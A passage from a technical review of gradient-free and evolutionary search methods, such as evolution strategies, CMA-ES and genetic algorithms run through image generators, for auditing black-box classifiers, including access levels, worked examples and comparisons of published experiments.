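# Gradient-Free and Evolutionary Search for Auditing Black-Box Models: Reach, Access Requirements and Limits Compared with White-Box Access

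## Auditing a model by searching for its failures

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination of whether the model, and the way its developer built it, meet stated requirements. Much of the work is testing, in which the auditor sends the model inputs and checks the outputs. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the standard test uses a fixed set of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. Researchers have also developed another approach for image classifiers and for machines such as autonomous cars and aircraft, in which an algorithm searches for inputs on which the model fails. Such a search can run without access to the model's inner workings. This is useful because outside evaluators of the most capable AI models can often only send queries and read the replies, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier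 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

A fixed test set can miss rare failures. FER 2013, a public collection of grey-scale face images in seven emotion classes, reserves 3,589 images for testing. Suppose a facial-expression classifier fails on a combination of face, pose and lighting that occurs in one face in ten thousand. A random sample of 3,589 faces then has roughly a 70% chance of containing no such face. If one does appear, it adds only a single error to the total, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. A larger test set would help, but Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that collecting a large, representative and correctly labelled one is often infeasible or extremely onerous. A larger test set also wouldn't fix the gaps it shares with the training set. Both usually come from the same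 collection, so if that collection has hardly any faces in dim light, the test set will have hardly any either.

The auditor could instead generate new faces at random and test each one. At a failure rate of one in ten thousand, finding a failure takes ten thousand queries on average, and almost every reply is a correct answer that does not help the auditor choose the next face. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call random search the naive approach and warn that rare failures can make it intractable. The methods they review score each trial by how close it came to a failure, so that later trials can build on the near misses.

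### The search loop

The audited model f takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The auditor chooses a numerical fitness score S that rises as the output gets closer to the failure sought. The audit then becomes the optimisation problem of finding the input x that maximises S(f(x)).

In the face example, let the classifier return a probability for each of the seven emotions, and let the auditor look for a happy face that it misclassifies. A suitable score is the highest probability among the six wrong emotions minus the probability of "happy". A face with 0.90 for happy and at most 0.04 for anything else scores −0.86. Another, with 0.55 for happy and 0.38 for surprised, scores −0.17. An ordinary test counts both as correct. The score separates them, and a search can keep varying the second face until the score rises above zero, the point at which the classifier's top answer becomes wrong.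 (Corso and colleagues set the problem up the other way round, as a cost that the search minimises, with failure below a threshold.)

The search also needs a way to vary a face. A grey-scale image of 48 by 48 pixels is a list of 2,304 numbers, and almost every way of filling in the list gives visual noise. A search that changes pixels freely is likely to drift into that noise, while one that makes only tiny changes stays close to the photographs it started from. *SINVAD* (2020), which introduced a search tool for image classifiers, argues that images produced by tweaking a few pixels are often unhelpful, because the auditor wants to learn about scenes that could really occur. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) says the most interesting finds are normal-looking images that resemble the training data but still trigger failures.

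Auditors therefore use a generator to produce images for the audited model. Two common types are the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short vectors and rebuild them, and the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Either provides a function G that turns a latent vector z, perhaps a hundred numbers long, into an image G(z). Small changes to z can alter style, pose or colour, as *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) explains, whereas equally small changes to the pixels would only add grain. The auditor then searches for the z that maximizes S(f(G(z))).

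In each turn of the loop, the optimiser, the algorithm that selects what to try next, proposes a latent vector, and the generator turns it into a face. The audited model returns its output for that face, which uses one query, and the fitness score reduces the output to a single number. The optimiser uses this number to choose its next proposals. An evolution strategy, for instance, keeps the best vectors and adds random changes to them. The loop ends when the score crosses the failure threshold or when the auditor has used up the query budget, the number of calls to the audited model allowed in the audit.

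Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, built this loop around a classifier for FER 2013, with VAEs and GANs as generators. They aimed to explain the classifier by synthesising faces that it assigns to a chosen emotion with high confidence. They set a target output y, such as probability one for "surprised", and minimised the squared differences between y and the classifier's output C(G(z)), summed over the classes. An audit needs a different score and a check on the correct answer. The score limits what the audit can find. A search for happy faces that the classifier labels as surprised will not target faces whose label changes with skin tone unless the auditor also writes a score for that.

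### Levels of access

What the developer provides determines which scores and optimisers an auditor can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to the model and a further category of information about it. In the table, weights are the numbers set during training, activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, and fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples.

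| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets, write difficult inputs by hand, reuse inputs that defeated a similar open model, run gradient-free searches |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as output probabilities or embeddings (internal vectors that represent an input) | Also guide a search by that information |
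| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Also follow gradients, alter activations directly, study the internal computation, look for dormant capabilities by fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Aim the tests better and trace a failure to its source |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, whereas Casper and colleagues find it useful but insufficient for a rigorous one.

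Outside-the-box information supports the search by suggesting where to look. Learning that the training photographs included few people over seventy gives an auditor good reason to search among older faces, but it does not establish that the classifier fails on them. As Cen and Alur explain, the same training data can lead to many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only tests on the trained model show how it behaves. Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate dimension of access and add time as another. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some external evaluators have had a week or less.

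Sources disagree on what the labels in the table mean. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and require white-box access only when evaluators also specify their own training objective. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count the training data as part of white-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has deployment logs, system prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals. Corso and colleagues allow a system with known internals to count as a black box if it is too complex to reason about explicitly.

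Researchers differ on whether a search that uses a model's output probabilities counts as black-box. Barbalau and colleagues call their classifier a black box although their search relies on the probabilities it returns, and Riccio and Tonella likewise apply the term to tools that use a classifier's output probabilities. Casper and colleagues classify access to sampling probabilities as grey-box. The stricter usage seems preferable, since a search guided by probabilities cannot run unchanged on a service that returns only a label such as "happy". An audit report can avoid the ambiguity by listing exactly what the auditor received.

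### What a gradient is

The gradient of a score gives, for each number in the input, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. It is like the direction and steepness of the ground underfoot, which a walker on a foggy hillside can feel to find the way up. If the walker could only read an altimeter, they would have to take trial steps and compare the readings.

Computing a slope requires knowing the steps between input and output. A model that triples its input and then squares the result turns 1 into 3 and then 9. Around that input, the tripling multiplies any small change by 3 and the squaring multiplies it by 6, so the output rises 18 times as fast as the input. An outsider who sees only that 1 went in and 9 came out can't distinguish this model from one that multiplies its input by 9, which has a slope of 9.

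A neural network is a chain of such steps. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works backwards from the score to the input and multiplies the slopes of the steps. Those slopes depend on the model's weights and on its activations for the given input. In the search loop, the gradient of S(f(G(z))) with respect to z is the product of the slopes of S, f and G. The auditor wrote S and usually has the generator's weights, so the missing factor is the slope of f. To get it, the auditor needs either the audited model's weights or an interface through which the developer computes gradients for the auditor.

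An auditor without that help can estimate the slope by nudging each number in the latent vector z in turn and recording how the score changes. Barbalau and colleagues point out that this takes one call to the model per number at every step. Gradient-free optimisation uses only the scores at the points it has tried, so it doesn't need the slope.

### Generators and training data

The face generator in the example is the auditor's own tool. In other audits, the generator is the model being audited, such as an image generator that might produce prohibited pictures or a language model that might explain how to commit a crime. In that case f is the generator, x is a prompt, a seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) or a latent vector, and S rates the resulting image or text. The auditor doesn't need a separate G, though one may still help, for example a second language model that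 writes the prompts.

"Black-box" always describes the auditor's access to f. An auditor who tests a classifier by varying latent vectors in a private face generator needs only the classifier's outputs from its developer. But varying latent vectors inside a commercial image generator requires an interface that accepts them, which is more access than the ability to type a prompt.

The claim that a search needs "no training data" is similarly ambiguous. Barbalau and colleagues mean the data on which the developer trained the audited model, and the search loop never uses it. But checking the results can require it. Riccio and Tonella describe two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, that flag generated images outside the classifier's domain. Each relies on a VAE trained on the same data as the audited model. An auditor who lacks that data has to find a substitute or ask people to judge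 the images.

Every search of this kind needs data to train its generator. Barbalau and colleagues tried generators trained on the classifier's own training images, on a separate set of images, and on images that left out the emotion they were searching for. The method appeals to outsiders because it doesn't require the developer's data, but training the generator on the classifier's images removes that advantage. The other two options preserve it, though someone still has to collect images of faces.

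Finally, the phrase can refer to labelled examples of failures. To train a failure detector, an auditor would first need faces that the classifier had got wrong. A search can start without them because it uses a fitness score instead. The auditor still needs the correct answer for each face the search produces, and many tools try to get it by starting from images with known labels.

### What makes an audit robust

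A search-based audit is robust if its reported failures are real, other people can reproduce them, and the auditor does not overstate what a fruitless search shows.

A high score alone does not show that a model has failed, because a classifier returns an answer for any input in the right format. Riccio and Tonella observe that an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return an animal. They call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the model's domain. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely doctored picture of a dog may look unreal and still plainly show a dog.

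The auditor must also know the right answer. A search may begin with a happy face, but after enough changes to z the smile can disappear, and "neutral" is then correct. The score would still count that answer as an error, because it is computed from the classifier's output alone. Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the oracle problem. The usual solution is to make small changes to an input with a known label and assume that the label still applies, but somebody has to check that it does. If people cannot confidently name the expression on a generated face, the audit should not count it as a failure.

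To confirm a single failure, a second auditor needs the saved image and the same version of the audited model. To repeat the whole search, they also need the generator, the score, the optimiser's settings and the random seeds. Auditors have least control over the audited model, because developers update their systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for stable access to the same model even after a newer version has replaced it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state explicitly the conditions under which they are valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

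A search may find no failures because it used a poor score, a generator that cannot produce the relevant faces, or too few queries. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries to a black box cannot guarantee anything without further assumptions. Corso and colleagues note that proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. A negative result is defensible when it is reported with the limits of the search, for example that 10,000 queries with a given generator and score found no misclassified happy face.

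Claims about how common a failure is need the same restraint. Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks. A search deliberately steers towards inputs that cause failures, so a classifier that gets a fifth of the faces wrong in the final rounds will not necessarily get a fifth wrong in use.

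## Evolutionary search through a generator, step by step

Barbalau and colleagues argue that their search applies more broadly than gradient descent because it needs neither the weights nor the training data of the model under study. This advantage follows from how the algorithm works. They also report that it ran faster than a gradient method and got stuck less often, but only one experiment supports this.

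The search varies the latent vector z to minimise the squared error between the classifier's output and the target y, summed over the classes i:

Σᵢ (C(G(z))ᵢ − yᵢ)²

For a surprised face, y is 1 for "surprised" and 0 for the other six emotions. The sum is the fitness score, and lower is better. The score is 0 if the classifier assigns 100% probability to "surprised" and 2 if it assigns 100% to another emotion. If it assigns 95% to "surprised", the score is between about 0.003 and 0.005, depending on how it spreads the remaining 5%.

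The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw 50 latent vectors at random, with every number between −5 and 5. Turn each into a face, query the classifier and compute the score.
2. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores.
3. Make two altered copies of each survivor by adding a random change to every number. The changes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
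4. Pool the ten survivors with their 20 copies, score them, keep the best ten and go back to step 3.

Barbalau and colleagues add momentum to step 3. They store the change that produced each vector and move each new copy by 0.3 times that change plus 0.7 times a new random one. Their reasoning is that a vector that survived selection probably moved in a useful direction, so its copies should keep going roughly the same way. The 50 starting vectors have no previous change, so their copies get only the random change.

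The loop stops when all ten survivors meet the threshold, then returns the best one. An auditor who needs only one failure can stop at the first candidate that meets the threshold.

### One generation with invented numbers

Suppose the latent vector has two numbers, the classifier distinguishes three emotions, and the search keeps two vectors per round instead of ten. The values below are invented. A change of (0.40, 0.20) brought parent A to its position, and a change of (−0.20, 0.60) brought parent B to its position.

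| Candidate | Random draw | Change after momentum | Latent vector | Surprised / happy / neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | | | (1.00, −2.00) | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.260 |
| Copy A1 | (0.50, −0.10) | (0.47, −0.01) | (1.47, −2.01) | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Copy A2 | (−0.60, 0.40) | (−0.30, 0.34) | (0.70, −1.66) | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.515 |
| Parent B | | | (−0.50, 1.50) | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.380 |
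| Copy B1 | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.08, 0.53) | (−0.42, 2.03) | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.140 |
| Copy B2 | (−0.30, −0.70) | (−0.27, −0.31) | (−0.77, 1.19) | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.540 |

For copy A1, the first number changes by 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.47. Its score is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065. A1 and B1 have the lowest scores, so they replace both parents. The worst surviving score falls from 0.380 to 0.140, which is still far above the threshold, and the search continues. Since parents compete with their copies, the best score cannot get worse between rounds.

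At the real settings, the first round takes 50 queries. Each later round takes 30, because the published pseudocode scores the ten survivors again. A program that stored their scores would need only 20. The average run in the experiment took 263 queries, enough for about seven rounds after the first at 30 queries each, or eleven at 20.

### The experiment on facial expressions

The classifier was a VGG-16, a standard image network, with 67.4% accuracy on the FER 2013 test set. Barbalau and colleagues ran each search 1,000 times on one graphics card (GPU), trying each time to produce a face that the classifier labelled with more than 95% confidence. The gradient method had full access to the classifier's internals.

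| Method | Runs that converged | Average calls to the classifier | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolution strategy without momentum | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolution strategy with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

The evolution strategy with momentum was about 31 times as fast as gradient descent, although gradient descent made only about 1.4 times as many calls. Most of the speedup therefore came from faster calls, which took about 10 milliseconds each for gradient descent and under half a millisecond for the evolution strategy. Barbalau and colleagues attribute the difference to sending candidates through the classifier in batches and skipping backpropagation, but they did not time the two separately. Backpropagation typically doubles or triples the work of a call, so batching probably accounts for most of the 22-fold difference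 per call.

A remote service that answers one query at a time would remove much of this advantage. If each reply took 0.2 seconds, 263 calls would take 53 seconds and a gradient method's 378 calls would take 76 seconds, which brings the ratio back to 1.4. A service that accepts parallel requests would restore some of the advantage, because all the candidates in a round can be sent together. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) also found that speed depended on batching when they searched over the random noise from which an image generator starts. Each round was slow when candidates went through the model one by one and got faster as the batches grew.

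Gradient descent can also run in batches. *EvoTorch* (2023), which presents a software library for evolutionary search, includes a comparison that runs many copies of Adam, a common gradient method, in parallel, one for each candidate in the evolutionary population. Barbalau and colleagues did not include this control. They also measured their timings with a classifier running on their own hardware, and an auditor in that position often has the weights and could use gradients instead.

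The difference in reliability, 1,000 successes against 955, has a similar explanation. The evolution strategy starts from 50 points and drops the worst 40, while each gradient run starts from one. If the 45 failures were due to unlucky starting points, as Barbalau and colleagues suggest, a single restart would leave only about two of them. The choice of score may also have hurt the gradient method. In preliminary trials the gradient shrank from around 10⁻¹ to around 10⁻⁸ within five steps, so they gave gradient descent momentum as well. Squared error on probabilities is prone to such shrinking because the probabilities barely change when a classifier is almost certain of a wrong answer. A score based on the logarithm of the probability would probably have kept the gradient large enough to use.

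The experiment shows that a search without gradients can reach a confident prediction every time, with fewer calls than a method that has them. It also took fewer calls than estimating a single gradient by changing each latent number in turn. But the experiment covers only one gradient method and one classifier of small grey-scale faces, so it does not show that evolution beats gradients in general. The search space was also moderate. Barbalau and colleagues say they needed fewer calls than the latent vector has numbers, so the vector must have had more than 263 numbers, compared with 2,304 pixels in the image.

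The claim about reach doesn't depend on the algorithm doing better in this comparison. The algorithm uses only the classifier's outputs, and Barbalau and colleagues also ran it on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. A forest's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so even an auditor with the complete model would find no useful gradient. But the search still needs a generator and, in this form, the classifier's probabilities. Its 1,000 converged runs also found confident predictions rather than classifier failures.

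### What the settings do

The supplement to the same paper varies the settings one at a time. The number of survivors matters most. The average falls from 263 calls to 167 with five survivors instead of ten, and rises to 640 with 30. This is partly because the search stops only when every survivor has passed. An auditor with a tight query budget is therefore better off keeping few survivors, though they may then all descend from one starting face and show the same failure.

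Momentum saves 19% of the calls, but mixing in an old change also shrinks the typical step from 0.5 to roughly 0.37, and the smaller steps alone could explain the saving. A supplementary run with momentum used random changes of 0.7, which brought the typical step back to about 0.5. The search took 278 calls, against 323 without momentum, so momentum itself seems to help, by perhaps 14%. Small differences in these averages deserve little weight, though, since searches with initial populations of 40, 50 and 60 took 248, 263 and 251 calls, with no clear trend.

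### CMA-ES

The scheme of Barbalau and colleagues uses the same size of random change in every direction and every round. This is a drawback if one direction in latent space transforms the face and another hardly alters it, or if the search needs large steps early and small ones near the end. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adjusts both the size and the shape of its steps. *DeepMasterPrints* (2017) had already used it to search a latent space for synthetic fingerprints, each meant to match many people's.

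CMA-ES does not keep a set of surviving vectors. It keeps a description of a cloud from which it draws new ones, consisting of a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix, a table that records how pairs of numbers should vary together. Each round has four parts:

1. Draw a set of candidates from the cloud and rank them by score.
2. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best.
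3. Adjust the step size. The algorithm keeps a running record of recent moves of the centre, in which older moves gradually fade. If the moves point the same way, the recorded path is longer than chance would produce, and the step size grows. If they cancel out, it shrinks. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) sets out this rule.
4. Update the covariance matrix from the path of the centre and from the steps that produced the best candidates. If good faces kept coming from raising the third latent number while lowering the seventh, later draws will make that combination more often.

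The usual number of candidates per round, or population size, is 4 + 3 ln n, where n is the length of the latent vector and the logarithm term is rounded down. A vector of 100 numbers therefore gets 17 candidates. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial, advises users to change mainly this setting and leave the others alone. More candidates make the search more global and more robust, but slower to converge. The tutorial also recommends restarting the search with a larger population each time. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) uses the same default for the starting population size.

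Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared 12 gradient-free optimisers on finding images that strongly activate a chosen unit in an image network. This task has the same structure as an audit, because a GAN turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into an image and the optimiser receives only the unit's response. They ran each optimiser at its default settings with 3,000 evaluations and scored each result as a fraction of the highest response any run had reached for that unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70, differential evolution 0.33, a simpler evolution strategy 0.29 and random search 0.14.

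The covariance matrix contributed almost nothing to CMA-ES's success. With a latent vector of 4,096 numbers, the default settings update the matrix so slowly that the cloud was still nearly spherical at the end. Wang and Ponce credit the success to local search along directions that visibly change the image, and to steps that became smaller relative to the length of the latent vector. Their own version, which never updates the matrix and shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, did slightly better than CMA-ES on average. For an auditor with a long latent vector, controlling the step size therefore matters more than adapting the covariance matrix.

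The full matrix also requires a lot of computation, because it has n² entries, or nearly 17 million for 4,096 latent numbers. A variant that stores only the diagonal, and so adjusts each latent number separately, scored 0.68 in the same benchmark in roughly a quarter of the running time. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) used LM-MA-ES, a different variant built for long vectors, to evolve synthetic faces. These variants reduce the work done on the auditor's own computer, but not the number of queries to the audited model.

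### Differential evolution and genetic algorithms

Differential evolution takes its step sizes from the population. For each vector, the algorithm picks three others at random, a, b and c, and computes a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed factor, often around 0.8. It then copies some numbers from the result into a copy of the original vector, and this mixture replaces the original only if it scores at least as well. Early on, the vectors lie far apart, so b − c is large and the search takes big steps. As the vectors gather around a good region, the steps shrink without any separate rule. The method needs many queries because the population has to be large enough to offer a variety of differences, and users often choose several vectors for each dimension.

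Genetic algorithms add crossover, in which a child takes some of its numbers from one parent and the rest from another. If one face scores high because of a tilted head and another because of dim lighting, a child might get both. This only works if the generator encodes head position and lighting in separate parts of the latent vector. Many generators spread both across all the numbers, which makes crossover closer to a large random jump between two good points. Such a jump can still help the search leave a region that has stopped producing improvements.

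In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) applied a genetic algorithm of this kind to two classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST with over 99% accuracy. The other sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 94.4% accuracy. The generators were GANs that take a class label along with the latent vector, so the auditor can request an image of a 3 and count any other answer from the classifier as an error. The latent vectors had 100 numbers for digits and 80 for photographs.

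To choose a parent, the algorithm draws three vectors at random and takes the best. It swaps a stretch of numbers between two parents and adds random changes with a standard deviation of 1. The search ran 30 times for every class, each time for 400 generations, with a population of 50 for digits and 100 for photographs. The experiments used two fitness scores. One rewards images for which the classifier's highest probability is low. The other rewards a small gap between the two highest probabilities and a low probability for the correct class.

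With the second score, 35% of the 1.5 million generated digits and 75% of the photographs fooled the classifier, compared with 24% and 58% with the first. These percentages don't measure error rates on ordinary images. They cover all the images produced during the search, so thousands may be slight variants of one ancestor. Results varied greatly by class; the search produced 108,399 misclassified 3s but only 1,698 misclassified 9s.

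Nesmachnow and Toutouh also ran a simple local search with the same number of evaluations. It changes one vector at a time and restarts when it stops improving. The genetic algorithm found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified photographs. So the population and crossover helped, but the much simpler method still found about three-quarters as many failures.

A larger doubt is whether the images they found are valid test inputs. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they report no study in which anyone rated them. The second score also favours borderline pictures. Suppose the generator should have drawn a 3. If the classifier gives 0.51 to 9 and 0.49 to 3, the score is 1.49. If it gives 0.99 to 9 and 0.01 to 3, a far more serious error, the score is only 1.01. A digit that looks halfway between a 3 and a 9 would therefore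 score very well, but it would not be a valid test input. Still, the search found 22,976 images of a 3 to which the classifier gave a wrong label with more than 90% confidence. An audit should start with those and have people label a sample of them.

### Which method to use

Jajal and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with two evolution strategies on image generators, using a query budget of 240 images per prompt (15 rounds of 16 candidates). One of their measures was ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. The genetic algorithm's best images averaged 1.61, compared with 1.41 for random search and 1.39 and 1.26 for the two evolution strategies. With so few queries, the evolution strategies had hardly begun to benefit from adjusting the distributions they sample from.

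Jajal and colleagues recommend evolution strategies when there is more time, because the genetic algorithm's candidates soon became very similar while those of one evolution strategy stayed varied. In their runs, however, the genetic algorithm was still ahead after 50 rounds. Wang and Ponce provide better support for switching. With 3,000 evaluations, they found that CMA-ES reached responses 67% higher on average than a genetic algorithm, or 46% higher when they added heavy noise to the responses. These studies used different generators, scores and versions of the algorithms, so it is uncertain how many evaluations CMA-ES needs to overtake a genetic algorithm. With a few hundred queries, a small genetic algorithm or the scheme of Barbalau and colleagues is a reasonable choice. With several thousand queries and a real-valued latent vector, CMA-ES or its diagonal variant looks better.

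Differential evolution is harder to recommend for long latent vectors because it scored 0.33 in that benchmark. It suits short vectors of perhaps a dozen numbers, when the auditor can run many queries and doesn't want to choose a step size. An example would be the parameters of a simulated road scene, such as the position of a car and the angle of the sun.

Genetic algorithms have an advantage over CMA-ES when the input is not a list of ordinary numbers. CMA-ES averages its candidates, and an average of two sentences or two job categories is meaningless. Crossover can instead swap whole words or table columns. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, finds evolutionary search especially useful when changes to an input must respect rules about its meaning or structure.

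An auditor who can send a very large number of queries can combine methods. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) ran a genetic algorithm with 512 candidates for 100 generations and then passed the best solution to CMA-ES, because preliminary tests suggested that this kept CMA-ES from settling too early on a mediocre solution. The genetic algorithm alone took 51,200 evaluations. That was practical for the study's simulated control tasks, but few outside auditors could send that many queries.

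All these methods concentrate on the best-scoring regions, which is a drawback if the auditor wants to know how far a failure extends. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) also searches the latent space of a fixed generator, but with active learning, using a model of the results so far to choose the next point to query. It tries to map the whole region where the classifier gives images of one class the label of another. It missed the fewest failures in all nine of its comparisons, but it also flagged more images that the classifier got right.

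## What the audited model must return

A gradient-free search needs only the audited model's replies, so it can run where a gradient method cannot. Random forests and other tree ensembles are the clearest case, because their yes-or-no tests, such as "income above £35,000", leave no useful gradient. Other systems combine a neural network with rules. A lender might reject every applicant under 18 before the network runs, and send borderline cases to a clerk. The auditor wants to test the final decision, which depends partly on rules that have no gradient. A model offered as a remote service usually has a gradient, but the provider doesn't compute it for outsiders.

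### Counterfactuals on tree models

Yin and Yang (2024), in *CMACE*, compared a black-box search on tree models with a gradient method that has access to the trees. Both methods search for counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that alter the model's decision, such as the smallest rise in credit score that would get a refused loan approved. An auditor can use the same search to check whether a trivial change flips a decision.

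Yin and Yang used CMA-ES to search over the changes. They took the training examples that the model already placed in the desired class and gave most weight to those nearest the decision threshold. They then drew the first candidates from a distribution with the weighted mean and covariance of these examples. The rival method, FOCUS, replaces each sharp test in a tree with a smooth curve so that it can follow an approximate gradient.

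The comparison covered four datasets of 6 to 23 numerical features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Yin and Yang tested single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, and measured distance in two ways, which makes 24 combinations. Both methods found a counterfactual for every test input. CMACE's were closer on average in 22 combinations and tied in the other two. These are the random forest results for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

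| Dataset | Features | Mean distance, FOCUS | Mean distance, CMACE | Inputs for which CMACE was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc (credit) | 23 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 98.6% |
| Wine | 11 | 0.188 | 0.151 | 93.1% |
| Compas (criminal justice) | 6 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 88.4% |
| Shopping | 9 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 97.5% |

The reduction in mean distance ranged from 0% to 17% on single trees. The largest reduction, 52%, was on boosted trees with the shopping data.

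Yin and Yang judged the methods only on distance and on whether they found a counterfactual, not on how many calls each one needed. Their starting point also requires training examples and class probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

A search that beats FOCUS may still do worse than other methods that use the trees, because FOCUS follows an approximation of them. An auditor who has the trees can write the problem as constraints and have a solver compute the closest counterfactual exactly. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) implements four families of such solvers and compares them on ten datasets. If an exact solver finishes, no search can find a closer counterfactual under the same distance measure and constraints.

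CMACE also did well against BayCon, a black-box method that uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next query. On three kinds of model other than trees, CMACE's counterfactual was closer than BayCon's for 56% to 100% of inputs, and BayCon sometimes found none (at worst for 46 of 3,699 inputs). Yin and Yang doubt that their method would work well beyond about 1,000 features. That limit would suit tables but rule out searching directly over the pixels of most images.

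A good counterfactual should change the decision, stay close to the original and alter few features. The evolutionary algorithm in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) ranks these goals by importance. It compares two candidates on the most important goal first and moves to the next only if the difference is tiny, for example below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doyle-Finch and Freitas tested it against MOC, an older evolutionary method, on neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, with five datasets for each. It was clearly better at changing the decision and about equal on the other goals. Both methods are evolutionary, so the test doesn't show how either compares with gradient-based search.

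The most useful addition for auditors is a check on monotonicity. If a loan is approved for an applicant with a salary of £50,000, it should not be refused at a higher salary with everything else unchanged. An auditor can identify such a reversal as a failure without knowing the correct decision for either applicant.

### From full probabilities to a bare label

How well these searches work depends on how much the model returns. If it returns the probability of every class, an auditor can compute almost any score, including the margin between the right class and the most probable wrong one. Höllig, Thoma and Kulbach (2022), in *Evolutionary Counterfactual Visual Explanation*, searched for counterfactual images of digits and clothing using only one starting image and the full list of class probabilities, with no training data or generator. Their test runs kept 1,000 candidates for 100 generations,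 which required around 100,000 evaluations per image. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, aim to use fewer queries, with a Bayesian method that concentrates them where they are most informative about the decision boundary.

Some services return only the few most likely classes. The top two are enough to search for any misclassification of a happy face. As long as the classifier is right, "happy" comes first and the most likely wrong answer second, so the auditor can compute the exact margin between them. Searching for a particular error, such as "surprised", is harder. If "surprised" ranks fifth and the service returns three classes, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the third class. Faces for which that probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.02 may all get the same score. The search can lower the probability of "happy" instead, but it may then find a face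 classified as "neutral".

If the model returns only a label, a candidate scores 1 if it makes the model fail and 0 otherwise, so a near miss scores no better than a clear pass. Every candidate scores 0 until the first failure, so an evolution strategy that keeps ten of its 50 vectors has to pick them arbitrarily. If one random face in 10,000 makes the classifier fail, random sampling takes 10,000 queries on average to find a failure, with a 37% chance of finding none in 10,000 queries and a 5% chance of finding none in 30,000. An evolution strategy can do worse, because its copies cluster around the arbitrary survivors and leave the rest of the latent space untested. After the first failure, the search can test variations of it and will soon find more if failures lie close together.

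An auditor can sometimes avoid the flat score by starting with a face that the classifier already labels "surprised". The auditor moves it step by step towards the happy face and keeps only the steps that leave the label unchanged. The score is now the distance to the happy face, which the auditor can compute without the model. The search ends near the point where the label flips. Somebody still has to look at the final face, because it may really show surprise.

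The auditor can also query many slightly altered copies of each candidate and use the share that fail as the score. A hundred copies give a score in steps of 0.01 but require a hundred times as many queries. The score is still zero if the candidate is far from any failure.

### Pass-or-fail audits of commercial face services

Pass-or-fail feedback was nevertheless enough for two early audits of commercial services, both using Bayesian optimisation. In *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation*, McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor (2018) tested face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ with a computer-generated head. They varied its skin type, skin age, two angles of rotation, and how far its mouth and eyes were open. They scored each reply 0 if the service found the face and 1 if it didn't. The optimiser's statistical model smoothed these scores into an estimate for every combination of settings,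 including those not yet tried.

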